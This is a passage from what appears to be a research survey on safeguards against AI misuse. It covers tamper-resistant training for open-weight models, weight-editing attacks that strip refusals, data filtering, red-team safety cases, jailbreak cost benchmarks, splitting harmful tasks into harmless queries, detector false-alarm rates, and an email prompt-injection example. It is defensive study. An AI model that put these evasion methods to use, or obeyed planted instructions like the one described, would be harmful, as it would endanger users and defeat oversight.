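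Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of copyrighted works. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled at first instance that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics, which simple prompts had extracted. In the same month, the High Court in London ruled that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression a sufficient defence for copyrighted text because the harm lies in the output. On the Munich court's reasoning, however, the weights themselves can infringe, and an output filter would not change them.

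## Safeguards for models whose weights are published

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or withdraw it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that access rules and filters don't constrain someone who runs their own copy. The only protection left is what the developer built into the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them, so a safeguard's value depends on how much tampering it can withstand.

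Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, turn this into a test. A developer releases weights θ_G that carry a safeguard G, and an attacker with limited computing power changes them to attack(θ_G). The safeguard is tamper-resistant if

safety(attack(θ_G))

stays high across many strong attacks. The model must also stay useful, because a developer could otherwise pass the test by overwriting the weights with noise. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out attackers who could afford a significant fraction of the original training, since those people could train an unprotected model of their own.

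That still leaves a wide range of attackers. Ten harmless examples undid most of RMU's effect in the tests by Łucki and colleagues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo the defences that existed when they wrote. (A step is one update to the weights, usually based on a small batch of text.)

### Training against simulated attacks

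Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, rehearses the attack during training. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. In each later round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, and the developer adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would have turned out safer. The training minimises

λ_TR · (average of L_TR over the simulated attacks) + λ_retain · L_retain

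L_TR measures how badly the safeguard failed in the attacked copies, L_retain measures the damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λ coefficients set how much each term counts.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's error, the model blocked only the first few steps of an attack. When they instead made the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about every next word, the model eventually withstood the whole simulated attack.

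They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps, on protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Defence | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before the attacks | Hazardous biology after the attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of its protection where RMU lost nearly all of it, but it greatly reduced general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

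The average over 26 attacks also overstates the protection, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works best. TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added weights, and against some training settings that were not in its simulated attacks. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison, citing the compute it requires and other researchers' findings that it had difficulty resisting fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

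### Attacks that involve no training

Tamirisa and colleagues gave their attacker unrestricted access to the weights but tested only fine-tuning, which is one of several attacks such access allows. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known attacks that require no training. One edits the weights directly to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, and the other controls how the model's reply begins.

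They applied these to TAR and to SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Editing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was much more effective than the other attack. The figures are the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Set of harmful requests | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, edited weights | TAR, no attack | TAR, edited weights |
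|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

The edit barely changed either model's MMLU score, so the models lost little general knowledge. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer, which favours the attacker. But ten variants chosen using a separate sample achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96. The figures for TAR are less certain than they appear in the table, since the paper also gives 77% for HarmBench under what it describes as the same search.

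These results measure only whether a model would answer harmful requests. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful, and nobody checked whether the replies were correct or useful. The results also cover only the version of TAR that protects refusals, which was already weak in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Kuo and colleagues did not test the version that suppresses hazardous knowledge, so it is unknown whether the biology scores above would survive the same attacks.

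Their remedy is abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), named after abliteration, the weight edit. Like TAR, ART simulates an attack during training, but it simulates the edit instead of fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, ART cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76% to 55%. On its own, ART also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

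A separate experiment on the larger Llama model compared both kinds of attack:

| Defence | Fine-tuning succeeds | Edited weights succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR helped much less against the edit than against fine-tuning. Even with both defences, the edit succeeded two times in three. A developer who tests an open-weight model only against fine-tuning has therefore tested it against a narrower attacker than "white-box" implies. Kuo and colleagues think the defences fail because they leave the harmful knowledge in the model, where an attacker who finds a new way around the refusals can reach it.

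### Filtering the training data

An attacker cannot recover dangerous material that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models from scratch on data with such material filtered out.

The first stage of their filter searched each document for key terms, which a language model had listed from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a second stage, a small classifier that the researchers had trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

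The study compared two filters. The strong filter dropped every document that the term list flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a short final phase. The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5%. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

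O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, far above chance, so they revised the test before using it to measure the results. They kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone, and they added a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Some of the middling scores in earlier unlearning studies may be partly due to test-taking tricks.

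The main rival defence was circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that dangerous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues also combined it with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out hidden abilities and then trains against those abilities. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave lower scores, close to random guessing, when the model rated each answer separately. Neither did much harm to unrelated abilities.

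The models differed in how well they resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as earlier defences by the researchers' estimate. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. Filtering did worse than circuit breaking against only one attack, which disturbed the model's activations, and only on multiple-choice questions.

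Teaching the filtered models false biology did not help further. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the altered versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because the documents still taught them enough about the subject to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work better for some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the difference arises because scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a bad request. A developer worried about harassment should not expect the biology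 results to carry over.

### What 10,000 steps cost

The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If this is the time for one run, and an H200 rents for $4 an hour (an assumed price), the attack costs

2 × 17 × $4 = $136

Fine-tuning that takes 34 hours of computing would cost $68 at $2 an hour, or $204 at $6 an hour. RAND's lowest tier of attacker, an amateur with several days to spare, has a budget of $1,000. Anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model could therefore afford the computing.

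The attack also used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion that each model had already seen in training. Raising that to 1% would cost an attacker about $2,500 at the same price, well within the $10,000 that RAND allows a single professional hacker. O'Brien and colleagues did not test an attack that long. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

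O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the harder to get. Judging by what WMDP cost to produce, they think good material for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. But they say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do. A biologist who already has the right papers might pay far less.

| Attacker with a copy of the filtered model | Would filtering stop them? |
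|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on harmless text | Yes, in the tests so far |
| Has $1,000 and no specialist documents | Probably |
| Has the WMDP documents and about $136 of computing | Largely, in the tests so far |
| Has $1 million and trained biologists | Probably not |
| Downloads a copy that such a group has already altered | No |

The last row matters because only one person has to do the work, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore plan for the most capable group that might share its results, even if the developer worries most about novices.

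### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Shumailov and colleagues predicted this weakness for perfect unlearning, and it matters in practice because many people connect models to search tools.

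Filtered models that also had circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when the abstract they were given contained the answer, and they resisted attacks on their activations better than models with either defence alone. But no combination of the defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is convincing for single facts but less so for a long project, where a model might help someone connect and apply many papers they could not follow unaided. Multiple-choice questions do not test for that kind of help.

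The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. The host could give a filtered model a database of sensitive biology when serving approved researchers, and withhold the database from everyone else.

### Distillation after unlearning

A developer who has already trained a model can't filter its data, but can still use the imitation method of Lee and colleagues, known as distillation. Their cheaper variant, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a fresh one:

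θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise and β sets its scale. The important setting is α, which controls how much of the old weights is lost, from none at zero to all at one. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the developer needs more computation to repair the model. In the experiments on removing Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with computation. In those on removing multiplication and division, the method helped little when α was below 0.55.

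UNDO's main advantage over filtering is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, while filtering has to check all of it. UNDO needs so few labels because it trains a new model on the unlearned model's outputs, so the new model lacks the same knowledge. But UNDO at its strongest needs most of the computation of a full training run, while O'Brien and colleagues' filter needed little. UNDO makes more sense for a developer who did not filter in time, or who was going to distil the model anyway to make it cheaper to run.

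The evidence for UNDO is weaker on hazardous knowledge than on Korean. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with α at only 0.25 and tried seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO consistently slowed the recovery of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original training, and a developer with more computing power could test this. The attacks to restore Korean and arithmetic lasted at most 500 steps, a twentieth as long as the longest attacks on the filtered models.

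Distillation can also protect against a much weaker adversary, one who can only write prompts. *DUET* (2026) starts with a model that avoids a topic only because of an instruction placed before each prompt. When a user told this model to ignore its instructions, its score on 500 questions about Harry Potter rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost as high as without the instruction. A second model, trained to imitate the first, kept its low score under the same attack. This result provides little evidence of protection against anyone who can alter the weights.

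### OpenAI's simulated attacker

A developer can also assume that every safeguard will fail and ask how dangerous the model would then be. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that developers of open-weight models test this thoroughly. OpenAI did so in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

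They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget places the attacker between RAND's third and fourth tiers, or in the fourth of Zhang's five financial tiers. It is thousands of times the cost of the attack on the filtered models.

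Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a model available only through OpenAI's services. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It could not match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

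The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on another organisation's network probably could not.

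OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. The company also examined whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get elsewhere. They warn that this comparison is not enough, because successive releases could each add a little capability until open-weight models became very dangerous.

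The experiment also suggests that partial filtering is much less effective than removing nearly all the relevant documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved.

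The method assumes that OpenAI's researchers can do at least as much as the attacker. That is plausible for training technique, since they used the company's own best methods, but less certain for data and tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more from further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. The estimate also reflects the methods available at release, and the weights will still be available to people who have better methods later.

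METR (2025) reviewed the method before release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight and partly addressed one more.

OpenAI partly addressed the request for clear criteria for the High level. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders can therefore see which attacker OpenAI simulated, but not what result would have stopped the release. METR also notes that OpenAI excluded attackers who use a model someone else has retrained. If a biology start-up retrained the model extensively for legitimate work and then published the new weights, anyone who downloaded them would benefit from a larger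 investment than the one OpenAI tested.

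## A hosted assistant defended against novices with limited time and money

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests, ban users and repair safeguards that fail. These measures only need to make misuse so slow that the people the company worries about give up or fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could argue that its safeguards achieve this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. The company in the example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't specify what kind of harm the company fears.

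### Who counts as a novice

In this safety case, a novice is one person with little or no experience relevant to the harm and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt is more than two weeks' effort by a novice to cause large-scale harm. The budget limit falls in the second of Zhang's five financial tiers and between the budgets of RAND's second and third attacker tiers. These definitions are more specific than most descriptions in developers' own policies because they give an evaluator a budget limit and a minimum amount of time.

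Someone who has never worked in a laboratory but spends every evening getting round chatbots' safeguards is still a novice, because the definition does not cover skill at jailbreaking. Clymer and colleagues allow for this through the red team, which tries to defeat the safeguards before real attackers do. The company hires red-teamers for their skill at evasion and gives them at least the information and resources a novice would have, including other AI models and money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. It pays them a bonus for success, and they hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the model to pass the test.

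The two-week minimum also limits what the safety case can cover. The case assumes that nobody succeeds faster, which gives the company time to notice a problem and react. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to argue for harms that need only a few requests.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

The hypothetical company trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its safeguards on new ones every day.

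To test these defences, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red team members work through the set in any order, and the company grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Each member's results form a safeguard evasion cost curve, which relates the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. Banning red team members would interrupt the test, so the company adds a time penalty instead. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

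The time-cost curve p(t) gives the chance that a novice who spends time t succeeds. It has three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an unguarded assistant, and p_post with the safeguards in place. The evasion results turn the second into the third:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. With safeguards in place, a novice needs 30 days plus the time spent on jailbreaks to make the progress they would have made in 30 days without safeguards.

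The last curve is the willingness-to-pay distribution f(t), which describes how long novices persist before they stop. If novices make a attempts a year and each success causes average damage D, the yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift from the guarded assistant is R_post − R_none, the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. Only E(r) comes directly from the red team. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities inform p_pre, and experts have to estimate a, D, f and p_none.

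### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The safeguards require two days of evasion for every day of useful work, so a novice who spends 90 days gets 30 days of useful work.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded |
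|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 270 days | 10% | 1% | 8% | 2% |

Weighting each row by its share gives an average chance of success of 0.13% without the assistant, 1.7% with the unguarded one and 0.35% with the guarded one. The expected yearly damage is therefore $26 million, $340 million and $70 million, so the unguarded assistant adds $314 million and the guarded one adds $44 million. If the company's limit on added damage is $50 million a year, it can release the guarded assistant.

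Now suppose that novices are more patient, so that 20% persist for 270 days and 50% stop after 30. The guarded assistant's uplift rises to $64 million, which is over the limit, even though its safeguards have not changed. The decision to release therefore depends on an estimate of how long novices will persist, which no test of the model can provide.

Average evasion times can also be misleading. If the novices are as patient as in the table, but one in ten finds a jailbreak that removes the delay, the uplift is $71 million. A company needs to know how much its red team members differ, and Clymer and colleagues fit a separate curve for each member, then combine the curves.

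The equations can give a negative value for the risk the assistant adds. If evasion took eight days for every useful day, the guarded assistant would carry a risk of $10 million, less than the $26 million without any assistant. This happens because the equations assume that novices send the same requests however long evasion takes, whereas a sensible novice would give up on the assistant and work without it. Using the larger of p_post(t) and p_none(t) would correct this.

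Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a company can choose its estimates so that the errors overstate the risk. This seems hardest for the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed, because an assistant known for being helpful might attract people who would never otherwise have tried, and nobody knows how many. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that if every estimate is very cautious, the result may raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

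### When a jailbreak appears after release

Many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is public, so the red team in the safety case keeps working after release and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a novice might. The company promises to bring the risk back under control within a month of seeing that the risk will exceed the limit. In an extreme case, it would restrict access to the assistant.

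Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether a month is soon enough. Novices begin their attempts on random dates, and on one day a universal jailbreak, which works for practically any request, defeats all the safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt then continue at the faster pace of someone with an unguarded assistant. In their example, the yearly risk passes the limit only after three months, because most attempts take a long time to succeed.

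However, the simulation assumes the jailbreak does not prompt more people to try. A widely publicised jailbreak probably would, and the company would then have less than three months.

### Dollars, calls and computation

The safety case measures a novice's effort in time. Researchers proposed other units in 2026, and each unit suits a different attacker.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate what a jailbreak costs in dollars. They work with FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red team member assembled another 500. They tried these on harmful requests in five domains, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. These are their results from July 2026:

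| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Spending per jailbreak found | Expected cost of finding the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206; over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581; over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |
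| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The fourth column divides the total spending on random search by the number of jailbreaks found. The last column is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, discards it if fewer than four work, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The expected cost is

c · (8 + 95s) · (n / W) · d

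where c is the price of a query, s is the average chance that a candidate survives the first test, n is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and d corrects for near-duplicates. The quick first test saves a lot of money. Without it, the cost for Grok 4.5 in chemistry rises from $102 to $719.

A novice with $30,000 could easily afford to break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five domains. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound for cases where random search found nothing, so the true cost could be much higher. But the bound is less than half the novice's budget, so these results alone cannot establish that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand this novice.

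The choice of threat matters as much as the budget. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 would mislead a company that worried only about biological weapons, because neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can work better against the most robust models but cost more to run. They also assume that the attacker has their software, and their price covers queries but not the attacker's labour or replacing banned accounts. A novice without the software would probably pay more, while an expert with better methods might pay less. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the model's answers were accurate or how much they would help someone.

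The host of an assistant can see every call to the model and ban the caller, so the number of calls may limit an attacker more than money does. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 11 attacks at equal numbers of calls. Its measure, ASR@B, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the first B calls produces a harmful answer.

The best attack depends on how many calls the attacker can make. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TAP, which uses a second model to refine its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt and tries again, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. A simple method also did well with only one call, as a single fixed template succeeded on 62% of requests.

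Suppose a host closes an account after ten suspicious calls and a new account takes two days to get. An attack that works on the fourth call adds no delay for the novice. One that works on the hundredth call uses up nine accounts first, which adds 18 days. A company could convert call counts like these into the evasion times that the safety case needs, but it would have to measure its own bans, because He and colleagues count calls without banning anyone.

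The comparison also records calls to the attacker's own model separately, since the host cannot see them. ReNeLLM, the most successful attack on average, needed only 3.9 calls to the target but many more to the model that rewrote its prompts. Four of the five target models were open-weight, so the comparison is weak evidence about the filters a host can add.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the computation used by the target model, any attacking model and the judge that checks for success. It measures how much computation an attack needs before half of the harmful requests have succeeded, and how much success the attack gains per unit of computation. The paper tests three attacks on ten open models, with at most ten steps per request.

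Making a model larger mainly hindered the attack that needed more computation. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), the computation needed by GCG, an automated search, rose by a factor of 20, while that needed by an attack that picks from eight ready-made templates rose by a factor of only 2.8. On the larger model, the template attack achieved about 18 times as much success per unit of computation as GCG.

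Later training sometimes made a model easier to attack. The templates succeeded on 50% of requests to one version of Tulu 3, an open model, and on 90% after two further stages of training. Protection can also be uneven across subjects. In a model with special safety training, attackers needed about five times as much computation to get help with harassment as with cybercrime.

The computation an attack requires is unlikely to stop the novice in the safety case. The template attack took at most about an hour on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about 18 seconds each. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that is at most about 2 cents per request. Measuring computation is more useful for comparing models, or for assessing attackers who run compute-heavy searches on a copy of the weights.

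Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test closed frontier models or attacks tailored to a particular defence. They also counted every successful attack equally, whether the answer was mildly offensive or seriously dangerous.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless questions

All three of these measures start from a request that is harmful in itself, which a careful attacker may never send. In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of someone splitting a task into questions that each look harmless.

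They study an attacker with two models. One is weak but has no safeguards, and runs on the attacker's own computer. The other is strong but refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task into innocuous questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The uplift is

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with both models and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone.

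Most existing tests cannot measure this. If the weak model can already do a task, the strong one adds nothing, and if the strong model answers the question openly, the attacker has no need to hide. Brown and colleagues therefore had a strong model rewrite questions from WMDP to be more harmful and more difficult. They kept a question if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained from 4,800 candidates.

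| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Task split into harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The figures are the share of questions that the attacker answered correctly with up to twelve calls to the guarded model per question. The last column uses an improved version of the attack, in which the researchers trained the weak model to split questions well, using only harmless examples. Splitting the task helped most against GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks well. In the version without this training, GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48.3% of the smaller ones.

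Some of the increase may come from guessing, because a refusal scores nothing and a guess is sometimes right. But if the rewritten questions kept WMDP's four options, the result for GPT-5 is about twice the 25% expected by chance. Brown and colleagues also selected questions that the weak models failed, which keeps the baseline low. They relied on agreement between models, rather than on experts, to decide which answers were correct. The experiment is good evidence that splitting a task evades refusals, but weaker evidence of how much splitting would help a real attacker.

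Testing requests one at a time misses this attacker because the harm comes from their combination. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts, could distinguish parts of refused questions from parts of acceptable ones. Its AUC was 0.60, slightly better than chance, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks. Training on examples of each attack raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, so the split questions were still harder to detect.

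Judging users worked better than judging individual requests. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of the most suspicious questions from a customer's whole history, because an attacker can hide incriminating questions from a host that checks only recent ones by asking many harmless ones afterwards. They had a larger model judge the saved questions together, which raised that model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers who mixed in many harmless questions could still greatly increase the number of false alarms.

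The method works only if the host can connect all of a person's questions. Someone who opens several accounts, or divides the questions among several companies' assistants, leaves each detector with only part of the history. Identity checks help when someone opens several accounts, but not when they use several companies' assistants.

The safety case can cover this attacker, since its red team may split requests into parts and use other models. But a company would have to make sure that somebody on the team tries this, and that the test includes any monitoring of whole accounts.

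### Setting a threshold for false alarms

A detector usually gives each prompt a score, and the host acts on prompts that score above a chosen threshold. To set the threshold, the host usually picks a tolerable rate of false alarms, such as 5%, collects innocent prompts, and finds the score that only 5% of them exceed. This works only if the collected prompts resemble the innocent prompts that customers send.

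*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that a detection threshold set on one collection of prompts often gives a different false-alarm rate on another. It tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, and a simpler one that looks for unusual text, on four open models. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on curated instructions, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of innocent prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. On a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Some error was likely because the thresholds came from only 200 prompts, but chance could not explain most of the excess.

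The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if the host suspends people. Suppose a host suspends anyone with at least three flagged prompts out of 20, and that false alarms are independent. It would suspend about 7.5% of innocent customers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 94% at a rate of 27.2%, which is too many for any host to keep the rule for long. In practice, a person's prompts resemble one another, so false alarms would cluster on fewer people.

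Using real users' prompts to set the threshold brought false alarms close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. For a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, another open model. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

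Some kinds of attack got through almost every time. On Llama 3, MTK caught only 0.2% of the prompts of one such kind at the 5% threshold, despite an AUC of 0.918 for them. As with membership inference, a detector can do well on average but poorly at a low false-alarm rate. The AUC of 0.86 for Brown and colleagues' account monitoring is therefore not enough to tell how many covert attackers a host would catch at a false-alarm rate it could accept.

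Adding examples of the missed attack to MTK's reference data raised that attack's detection rate on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, a similar open model, the same change worsened detection of both the missed attack and the others. A host that patches its detector after each new jailbreak therefore needs to retest it against the old ones.

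Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks from attackers who did not try to evade the detectors, so an attacker who did try would probably succeed more often. Their models were also fairly small, and they did not test the detectors that commercial assistants use. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular product, but a host can run the same check on its own traffic.

The company in the safety case should first find a threshold that its real customers will tolerate, then measure how long the red team takes to get past it. If it runs the red team with a strict threshold and then relaxes the threshold after customers complain, it will have measured the evasion time of a system it no longer operates.

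## Agents that read content written by attackers

The safety case in the previous section concerns customers who misuse an assistant. Once an assistant can read email, browse the web and operate other software, people who are not customers can attack it too.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's new emails, looks up old ones and sends replies. Suppose a stranger sends the user a spam email containing an instruction to forward the private contents of the inbox to the stranger. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the spam too and may follow the instruction. This attack is an indirect prompt injection. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, because the user here is the victim and has asked for nothing improper.

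### What the attacker can write to, and what the agent can do

A stranger who plants text for an agent to read has no special access to the assistant and may never query the model, so a scale from black-box to white-box access would place them at or below its lowest level. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore records an attacker's position separately from their knowledge. An external attacker with black-box knowledge needs only what NIST calls resource control, which here means the ability to place text where the agent will find it.

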